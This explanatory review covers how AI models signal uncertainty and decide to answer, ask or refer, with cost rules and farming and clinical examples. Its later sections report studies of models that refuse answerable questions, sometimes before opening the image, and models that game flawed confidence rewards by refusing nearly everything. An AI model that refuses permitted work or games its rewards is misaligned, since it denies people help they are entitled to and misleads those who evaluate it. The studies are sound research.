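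Monitoring was too slow to catch small changes of this kind. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labeled 5% of requests and checked for a rise in errors at 40 points. When 2.5% of the confident, correct answers had become errors, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 labeled probes only 11.3% of the time. A certificate can therefore be out of date long before anyone has evidence of it.

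### StratCP: guarantees for patients the model refers

A hospital that refers some patients to a clinician may want one guarantee for the patients it acts on and another for those it refers. Ordinary conformal prediction provides neither. If 95% of the prediction sets for 1,000 patients contain the right diagnosis, the rate could be 99% for the 600 easy patients and only 89% for the 400 difficult ones who are referred.

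StratCP, from Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, provides both guarantees without retraining the model. It first uses conformal selection to choose patients for immediate action, keeping the average share of wrong diagnoses among them below a limit such as 5%. It then applies the same selection rule to the calibration patients and uses only those it would have referred to build sets of possible diagnoses for the referred patients. It can also use clinical guidelines to favor sets of related diseases, such as neighboring stages of retinopathy, which helps a clinician plan the next test.

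In a test with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119 patients whose diagnoses the hospital could act on, and 4.8% of those diagnoses were wrong. Standard conformal prediction selected 98 patients, with 4.0% wrong, so both methods stayed within the 5% limit. For a mutation that helps classify brain tumors, 4.6% of the positive predictions StratCP selected were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method.

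StratCP corrects for referred patients being harder than average, but not for a change of hospital. It requires labeled calibration data from the setting where the hospital will use it. A hospital that borrowed another hospital's calibration data would have the same problem as the chemists who calibrated on familiar molecules, and both guarantees could fail.

### SHIFT-JEV: certified abstention in several contexts

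*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for decision models, which choose among fixed options. The method estimates the risk of an error from several signals, including the entropy, the gap between the two likeliest options and the number of options. It uses half of the calibration data to fit this risk score and propose thresholds. It uses the other half to certify the thresholds, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first that fails. Each known context gets its own threshold, and inputs that resemble no known context get a stricter one.

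The guarantee covers only known contexts. If new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data for their context, the error rate on accepted cases stays below the limit with at least 90% probability. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they tested two models under nine changed conditions, such as new subjects, rarer labels and reworded options. With three training runs, this made 27 tests per model. The table shows how many tests exceeded a 10% limit on the error rate for accepted cases.

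| Rule for answering | Small model: tests over the limit | Small model: coverage | Larger model: tests over the limit | Larger model: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Conformal set with one answer | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Learned risk score, one certified threshold | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |

The choice of score mattered more than the separate thresholds. The first and third rules use the same certification procedure, but the learned score had far fewer failures on the small model. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the highest probability does not transfer well between questions with different numbers of options. The conformal sets did badly partly because they guarantee that the set contains the right answer, not that single-answer sets are rarely wrong.

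Applying the stricter threshold to every input reduced the failures to 3 and 2, though the researchers noticed this only after seeing the results. A 5% limit was too demanding, because the small model avoided errors only by answering none of the changed inputs.

When the right option was removed from the list, even the full method abstained in only about 40% of cases and gave a wrong answer in the rest.

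SHIFT-JEV also monitors the stream of inputs and switches to the stricter threshold after an alarm. Detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal features almost always missed changes in label frequency. A test that compared the counts of predicted labels with their usual frequencies caught 95% of these changes on the small model and 99% on the larger one. Switching thresholds did not always bring streams within the 10% limit. On a set of exam questions, it reduced the share of streams over the limit from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

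### Which guarantees hold under which shift?

The table applies to conformal sets and certified thresholds. Temperature scaling often improves calibration when local labels are available, but even then it offers no comparable guarantee.

| What has changed | Old calibration data, unweighted | Old data, reweighted | New labeled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common each kind of input is | Can fail | Holds if the old data include every kind and the weights are accurate | Holds |
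| How common each answer is | Can fail | Holds with accurate weights for each answer | Holds |
| New kinds of input appear | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| The same input has a different answer | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| The right answer is missing from the list | Can fail | Can fail, unless the old data include such cases | Holds for certified thresholds, but for conformal sets only if such cases are rarer than the allowed miss rate |

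"Holds" in the last column means the promised error rate applies to later cases from the same context if the team chose the labeled cases at random, though the system may answer few of those later cases. Real contexts often combine several of these changes, and unlabeled data can't rule out a change in the link between input and answer. A team that doesn't know what has changed therefore needs labeled cases from the new context before it can rely on any of these guarantees.

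## Can models be trained to signal uncertainty in contexts they have not seen?

Models can be trained to do this to some extent. In one well-controlled experiment, rewarding a language model for reporting its confidence honestly roughly halved its calibration error on kinds of questions that were not in that training, though the remaining error was still large. Training that rewards only right answers tends to make models overconfident, and training them to say "I don't know" can make them refuse questions they could have answered.

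### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam on which a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, so guessing can only help. Developers use scores like these to compare models and often to train them, so the models learn to guess.

Suppose a language model takes a test of 100 questions about crop diseases. It knows the answers to 60. The other 40 are about an unfamiliar region, and its best guess on each has a 25% chance of being right. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.

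| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if it answers all 100 | Score if it declines the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing adds 10 points and 30 wrong answers, so the guessing model would rank higher on a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains false statements.

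They propose stating a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and declining otherwise. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

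The penalty removes the reason to guess, but the model still has to estimate p. Kalai and colleagues argue that this estimate matters most for facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model trained on it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong unless it learns to decline to answer. Facts about one district's clinics or crop varieties may be similarly rare.

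### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

Instead of fixing a threshold, a developer can have the model report a confidence q with each answer, then penalize the gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *Brier score* is the square of this gap. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

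The last term doesn't depend on q, and the one before it is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The gap has to be squared because with the plain gap, a model that is right 70% of the time would lose 0.42 points on average by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

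The Brier score alone has a loophole, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If the model reports its true chance p of being correct, its average reward is p − p(1−p), or p². This grows with p, so the model earns the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that chance accurately.

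The size of the penalty matters too. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with several rewards. The middle columns of the table below give the average reward on a question where the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The last column gives the model's accuracy after training on the hardest questions in one collection.

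| Reward | Best answer, 30% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right | 0.30 | 0 | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 if right, minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0 | 20.3% |
| 1 if right, minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0 | 9.6% |

With the doubled penalty, an honest attempt loses points on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%, so giving up scores higher. Accuracy fell by more than half on the hardest questions but by only 16% on the easiest. Models trained with such flawed rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The loss of accuracy varied with the training data. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one collection of math problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

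Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging the exam score over many thresholds gives a proper scoring rule, so the exam penalty and the scoring rule are versions of the same idea. If the threshold t is chosen at random, with low values more likely than high ones, and the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds t, its average exam score is the reward Damani and colleagues used.

### Calibrated confidence on new tasks

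Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of these passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They tested it on six collections not used in this training, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. Each cell gives the result on HotpotQA, then the average on the other six.

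| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% → 53.3% | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% → 53.9% | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% → 53.9% | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.66 → 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% → 56.2% | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.69 → 0.68 |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration on the new tasks worse than the base model's, and the trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Training with the combined reward lowered calibration error on the new tasks to 0.21, from 0.40 in the base model.

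That is still seven times the error on HotpotQA, but the ranking of answers was almost as good on new tasks as on the training task. This is encouraging, because recalibration can't repair a poor ranking.

The new tasks were unfamiliar only in a limited sense. All six collections are well-known public tests that may have been in the base model's original training data. Training that transfers from HotpotQA to trivia might not transfer to Tamil triage messages.

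Results were weaker when Damani and colleagues trained on math problems instead. On five other collections, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the base model. Adding a warm-up stage, in which the model imitated written analyses of uncertainty for 500 problems, improved the ECE and AUROC to 0.18 and 0.66. But it lowered accuracy on the new tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model forgot some of what it knew.

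Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its doubts. When the researchers prompted the model trained only for right answers to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on the new tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.26 even without that analysis. This model was still inconsistent on new tasks, where its confidence in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right.

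Several 2026 papers try to improve this kind of training. Reinforcement learning samples a model's responses and reinforces those that receive higher rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that what a model can learn this way depends on which confidence levels it already reports. A model that nearly always reports 95% will seldom try 40%, so training will seldom reinforce 40% even when it would receive a higher reward. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model on examples spread across the whole range of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) separates the training signals for accuracy and confidence, and reports better calibration in Llama and Qwen models without a loss of accuracy.

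### Training a model to decline

A developer can also show a model examples of what it should not answer. For image classifiers, the standard version is outlier exposure, which trains the network on familiar images x with their labels y and on deliberately unfamiliar images x′ without labels. With K labels, the quantity to minimize is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')$$

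The added term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the labels. A leaf classifier with four disease labels would learn to give each one a probability of 25% when given a photo of a hand or bare soil. The number λ sets how much this term counts relative to identifying diseases correctly.

The outlier exposure formula doesn't require low confidence on unfamiliar images that look different from the ones added in training. The lung-scan detector RF-Deep, which also learned from unfamiliar examples, missed more blood-clot scans when its training included no such scans. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate on altered versions of familiar objects.

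In the equivalent for language models, the developer asks the model many questions with known answers, keeps its right answers as training examples, and replaces its wrong ones with "I don't know". Fine-tuning on these examples should teach the model to decline to answer when it would have been wrong.

However, the model may learn a simpler pattern. If most of the replaced answers concern cassava, it can fit the examples by declining every question about cassava, including easy ones, while still guessing about yams. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that models struggle to transfer abstention learned this way to other domains. The paper adds that fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing tendency to abstain.

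*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) shows how hard it is to train models to refuse the right amount. The study used language models that search for information before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of refusal had little effect, and refusal rates stayed at around 10% to 13% however many examples the training data contained. After reinforcement learning that included unanswerable questions, one model refused 52.2% of the time, while a model that had first been fine-tuned kept answering the unanswerable questions.

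A small fixed reward for refusing was even worse. With a reward of 0.05, a model trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, answering should earn more on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. The model may have been right so rarely early in training that refusing earned more reward. Once it refused everything, it would no longer have produced the answers that could have earned more.

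An earlier method for unfamiliar languages requires no training. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), the model proposes an answer, writes feedback on it in three languages related to the language of the question, and then decides whether to abstain. Using related languages may reveal gaps in the model's knowledge that it would miss in one language. Training in English can also improve calibration in other languages. The fine-tuning runs by Du and colleagues reduced one model's calibration error outside English, though it remained higher than in English.

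### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some of these questions omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstention and agreed with human annotators in 88% of a sample.

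When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This was true even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its rate of appropriate abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact.

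Kirichenko and colleagues also measured abstention at different stages of training a model called Tülu 3. Fine-tuning on example conversations and on human preferences increased appropriate abstention in most situations, but the final stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced it. Abstention on questions with missing context, however, fell sharply in the first stage of fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. This drop matters for triage, where patients often leave out important details. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, some models almost never abstained when they should have.

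A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. But the prompt described the same kinds of situations as the test, so the result doesn't show that such a prompt would help in situations nobody had anticipated.

A model trained to give right answers may still have information about which questions it can't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a math problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain on unsolvable ones. This suggests that training could improve abstention by teaching models to act on information they already have.

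Greater reasoning effort still reduced abstention across OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), and model size made little difference. The paper tested whether models would decline flawed instructions for a robot, such as an order to pick up an object that is not in the picture. Six leading models abstained on 9.2% to 39.0% of the 6,069 tasks.

### Newer models that abstain too readily

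Many of the newest models abstain when they lack evidence, but some also refuse a large share of answerable questions. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about four decades of satellite images and asked each question three times. For 12 of the questions, the evidence was insufficient. The others required recognizing something in the images or calculating an answer. The table shows how often six of the models abstained.

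| Model | Insufficient evidence | Recognition questions | Calculation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model can decline nearly all the unanswerable questions without refusing many others, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did, although 12 questions is a small test. GPT-6.1 Sol refused far more recognition questions than GPT-6 Sol but correctly declined only one more unanswerable question.

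Many of the unnecessary refusals came before the model had properly examined the image. On recognition questions, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, typically made two or three tool calls before abstaining and five to ten before answering. When they abstained, they mostly had not opened an image. These refusals are therefore weak evidence of whether the image was hard to interpret.

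*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research findings, which often hold only for one place or season. Every question included an option to abstain and had two versions, one with the right answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models.

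Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is present, which is too harsh on a model that can't identify that answer. Such a model should abstain whether or not the right answer is present, and it can't detect when that answer is missing. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered, so abstaining may have prevented many errors. The models that almost never abstained are a clearer problem, because they picked a wrong answer nearly every time the right one was missing.

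### Do models use their confidence when they abstain?

Language models seem to use an internal measure of confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton tested four models that answer without reasoning at length. Each model answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. They then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain.

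For all four models, lower confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant facts. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

To test whether confidence caused the abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding or subtracting the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Pushing the model toward low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of questions, while pushing it toward high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the low-confidence condition and 53.7% in the high-confidence one. The internal signal therefore strongly affected whether Gemma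 answered but was only a modest guide to whether its answers were right.

GPT-4o also lost many right answers when it could abstain. It got 637 of the 1,000 questions right when it had to choose an answer. With the option to abstain, it declined 566 questions and answered 300 correctly and 134 incorrectly. The option thus reduced wrong answers by 229 and right answers by 337, raising accuracy on answered questions only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The prompt encouraged abstention with instructions to be cautious and a warning that some questions might have no right option, although all of them did.

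In another test, the researchers told the models to answer only above a stated confidence, much as Kalai and colleagues propose. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but the models did not apply them literally. Ideally, a model whose measured confidence is 80% would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%, while DeepSeek's model reached the same rate at 76%. Gemma barely responded to the instruction until the researchers reworded it. A team that sets a threshold in a prompt therefore needs to measure how the model responds to it.

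Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These statements had calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.27. Recalibrating them on 1,000 other questions from the same collection reduced the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032, but the AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.60, barely better than chance. This did not test new contexts, since both sets of questions came from one collection.

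### Declining for the wrong reasons

A model can learn to decline questions without learning when it is likely to be wrong. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested this with a prompt instead of training. The researchers showed 13 models an example of a question that a radiology report could not answer, with the appropriate refusal. The models then refused 272 answerable questions that they had previously attempted. Their earlier answers to those questions had an average F1 of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the questions they continued to answer, a difference that could be due to chance. On about three-quarters of the newly refused questions, the models had earlier scored an F1 of at least 0.5.

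Fine-tuning on many examples might teach a model to be more selective than one example in a prompt can, but it does not always succeed. The crop model learned to ask farmers for better photographs, yet it asked almost as often when its diagnosis was right as when it was wrong. In MedAbstain, too, one model's abstentions were no better targeted than random ones.

Whether a model abstains may also depend on the kind of question. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 66.7% of runs on recognition questions that required a map but in 2.0% of runs on calculation questions. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% of runs on the same map questions, so the questions themselves did not force models to abstain. But Terra may be worse at reading maps, in which case some of its caution was justified. Testing this would require making Terra answer the questions it refused and counting how many it got right.

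The same uncertainty applies to languages. A model that declines more often in Tamil than in English may be responding sensibly to a higher error rate in Tamil, or it may have learned to treat Tamil itself as a reason to decline. In the second case, it would decline Tamil questions it could answer about as often as those it would get wrong. Damani and colleagues' experiments on new tasks did not include this comparison, so they don't show whether rewarding honest confidence would prevent the problem.

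## When should a model answer, ask or refer, and how should it say so?

A model should answer when the downsides of its mistakes are, on average, smaller than those of the best alternative, such as requesting another photograph or sending the case to a person. Applying this rule requires confidence estimates that match the model's accuracy and a realistic estimate of the downsides of a referral. Wording the signal is harder because people often ignore a model's uncertainty. In one experiment, clinicians missed more treatments when a model abstained than when they worked without AI.

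### The cost rule

The standard rule for abstention comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a mistake costs m, a referral costs r, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. Answering costs (1 − p)m on average, so it is cheaper than referring when

$$(1-p)\,m < r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1-\frac{r}{m}$$

The model should answer only when its chance of error is below the loss from a referral divided by the loss from a mistake. If a referral is a loss of 1 and a mistake is a loss of 10, the chance of error must be below 0.10, so the threshold for the chance of being right is 0.90. The expected loss from answering is 0.5 when the answer is 95% likely to be right and 2 when it is 80% likely to be right, compared with 1 for a referral.

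Only the ratio of the penalties matters, not their absolute sizes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact confidence doesn't matter either, as long as it is on the correct side of the threshold.

The cost of a referral includes the mistakes of the person who receives it. If a clinician's time costs 0.5 per case, a mistake costs 10, and the clinician is wrong in 5% of cases, a referral costs 0.5 + 0.05 × 10, or 1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that lets this cost vary from case to case. A clinic could then set a lower threshold for a patient who lives two days' travel from a hospital than for one who lives next door.

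Some mistakes are also worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a disease, 2 for a false alarm and still 1 for a referral. If the patient has the disease with probability q, the average penalty is 10q for clearing the patient and 2(1 − q) for flagging them. The model should clear patients with a risk below 10%, flag those above 50% and refer those in between. It therefore needs more confidence to clear a patient (90%) than to flag one (50%).

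### When confidence is too high abroad

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes getting exact probabilities as impossible in practice. The invented leaf-disease model, whose confidence scores were far too high when it was used abroad, shows how much inexact probabilities can matter. The table gives the total cost of 1,000 cases when a referral costs 1 and a mistake costs 10.

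| Policy | Cost at home | Cost abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,300 | 4,700 |
| Answer if reported confidence is at least 0.90 | 700 | 2,500 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The confidence threshold is the cheapest policy in the familiar setting. In the unfamiliar one, it costs two and a half times as much as sending every case to a person, because the model answers 500 cases and gets 200 of them wrong. If the model's confidence had been accurate for that setting, the same rule would have referred every case.

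### When no expert is within reach

The rule applies differently when referral is slow or unreliable. India has fewer than one agricultural extension agent for every 750 farmers and Kenya fewer than one for every 1,000, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), which uses figures from 2019 and 2012.

Even a service that arranges its own referrals may not get answers. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, India, that answers from documents selected by doctors. When it finds no answer, it replies that it doesn't know and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers. In a trial with 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives, the chatbot forwarded 264 questions. At least three nurse-midwives had to agree on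 an answer, and they did so for only 19 questions. Those answers took about 59 hours on average to reach the health workers, who had usually found an answer elsewhere by then.

A referral that brings no answer is much the same as no advice. Suppose going without advice is a loss of 5 and a mistake is still a loss of 10. If only 7% of referrals bring an answer, as in Rajasthan, the expected loss from a referral is about 4.6, even ignoring the experts' time. The threshold for answering then falls from 0.90 to about 0.54. The real loss from a referral would be lower because the health workers have other sources of advice.

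A lower threshold does not make the answers better. If each referral carries a penalty of 5, the total penalty for the 1,000 cases abroad is 4,500 with the old threshold of 0.90, 4,700 if the model answers everything and 5,000 if it refers everything. The best of these policies lowers the penalty by only a tenth compared with the worst, so other kinds of response would help a remote service more than a finely tuned threshold.

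The threshold should also stay high for dangerous advice. If a wrong pesticide dose carries a penalty of 100 because it could poison someone, the threshold is 0.95 even when a referral carries a penalty of 5.

### Asking, listing possibilities and giving safe advice

The table lists the main responses, with invented messages.

| Response | When it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request a better photograph | The picture hides something another one could show | "The leaf is blurred. Please take another photo from closer up." |
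| Ask for a missing fact | One fact would change the advice | "How many days has the fever lasted?" |
| Ask for the place or season | Likely causes differ by region or growth stage | "Which district are you in, and when did you plant?" |
| Give several possibilities | Few remain, and the user can tell them apart | "This is rust or blight. Rust leaves orange powder on your finger." |
| Give only advice that is safe under all of them | The possibilities share a useful first step, and help is far away | "Remove the spotted leaves. Don't spray until you know the disease." |
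| Refer | Someone who can do better is available in time | "This software can't read scans from this machine reliably. A radiologist should read this one today." |
| Decline | The service doesn't cover the case, and more information wouldn't help | "This service doesn't cover cassava. Your farm office may be able to help." |

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to change what happens next. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a crop has rust, and that a mistake counts as a loss of 10 and a referral as a loss of 1. Answering immediately has an expected loss of 4. Asking for a second photograph adds a loss of 0.2 for the farmer's time. In 70% of cases, the photograph raises the model's confidence to 97% and the model answers. In the rest, it refers the farmer to an agronomist. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.71, which is less than the loss from an immediate referral.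 If the photograph helped in only 10% of cases, the expected loss would be 1.13 and the model should refer at once. A second photograph won't help if the disease is missing from the model's list.

Safe advice is most useful where referral is expensive. If rust and blight are equally likely and treating for the wrong one costs 10, guessing costs 5 on average. Removing the spotted leaves might cost 2 with either disease, because it slows the damage without stopping it. Referral is still better when an agronomist is nearby, because it costs 1. But if the same advice worked equally well in all 1,000 cases abroad, it would cost 2,000 in total, less than half the cost of the best policy that only answers or refers.

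*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advice service for farmers that uses several of these responses. If a photograph clearly shows one crop, the service searches only for guidance on that crop. If two crops are plausible, it offers both, and if its confidence is low, it asks for a new photograph. A farmer who asks which pesticide to spray without naming a crop gets a list of crops to choose from and some non-chemical advice in the meantime. If the photograph shows rice but the farmer asks about potatoes, the service gives no chemical advice until the farmer confirms the crop. It also deletes any dose that its official sources don't support.

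The service's components mostly worked as designed. The service stopped all 30 questions that named no crop and let through the 170 that did. It caught 453 of 454 conflicts between text and photograph, though the researchers had constructed 400 of these. It also removed 114 of the 118 wrong doses that the researchers had inserted into correct answers. These tests don't show whether farmers then made better decisions.

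KrishokTech uses fixed rules to decide when to ask. *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from real consultations with American agricultural experts, tested language models that had to make this decision themselves. Even the best models correctly chose between asking and answering only 63% of the time, though newer models may do better. About one in eight of the benchmark's single-question consultations depended on something unstated, such as the place or time of year. A phone can often supply both, so the model doesn't have to ask.

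Asking users questions can also make them more likely to accept faulty recommendations. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke one of the stated requirements, for example by exceeding a deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and spent about 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than one elsewhere (43%).

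The participants were not farmers or patients, and the researchers planted the faults. But a farmer who has just told an app the crop and district may similarly assume the advice takes both into account. An app could reduce this risk by repeating the facts it used and listing any relevant ones it lacks.

### Naming what is unfamiliar

A user can't tell what to do from a confidence of 55%, because the right next step depends on why the model is unsure. If the image is the problem, the user can take another one. If the crop is unfamiliar, the user needs someone who knows that crop; if the language is unfamiliar, a speaker or a tested translation; and if the region is unfamiliar, local advice or a laboratory test. A single novelty score can't distinguish these causes, so the system needs separate checks of image quality, crop, language and location.

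*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* similarly argues that most clinical systems combine uncertainty from ambiguous cases and uncertainty from the model's lack of experience in one score, so clinicians can't tell whether to consult an expert or accept some risk. Colored uncertainty maps on medical images often reflect gaps in the training data, but clinicians can mistake them for signs that the patient's condition is complicated.

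ASHABot shows how a bare "I don't know" can mislead. In a pilot, testers asked 374 questions and got this reply to 75 of them, mostly because of errors in transcribing or translating the question. The software often transcribed Antara, a contraceptive injection, as "Anna". The developers therefore added a transcript of spoken questions to the reply, so that the health worker could see the error and rephrase. Without the transcript, she might have concluded that the chatbot had no information on contraceptives.

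Naming the cause of a model's uncertainty can also reveal which question to ask. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's uncertainty among the facts it used. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, and more than half of its uncertainty came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said one would need to know how much he smoked. In a study, such explanations raised medical experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones, compared with an uncertainty score alone.

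### Confident wording in five languages

Language models can express how confident they are with phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely", but a phrase and its translation may affect people differently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured both how models use such phrases and how people respond to them.

To measure how confidently models word their answers, the researchers gave three models, including GPT-4o, the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included ten example answers, five worded confidently and five with doubt, so that the models would also express confidence or doubt. Three people per language then rated how certain each of GPT-4o's phrases sounded, from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted ratings of 6 and 7 as confident.

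In the behavioral experiment, 45 bilingual speakers per language saw difficult geography questions, half in English and half in their other language. They saw only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up themselves. The experiment excluded Mandarin because the models produced too few phrases expressing doubt in that language to compare.

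| Language | GPT-4o's confidently worded answers that were wrong | People relied on confident wording | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 18% | not tested | not tested |

Overall, 15% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong. The last column is only a rough estimate because it multiplies the two columns before it, which assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, and because it combines exam questions with geography questions.

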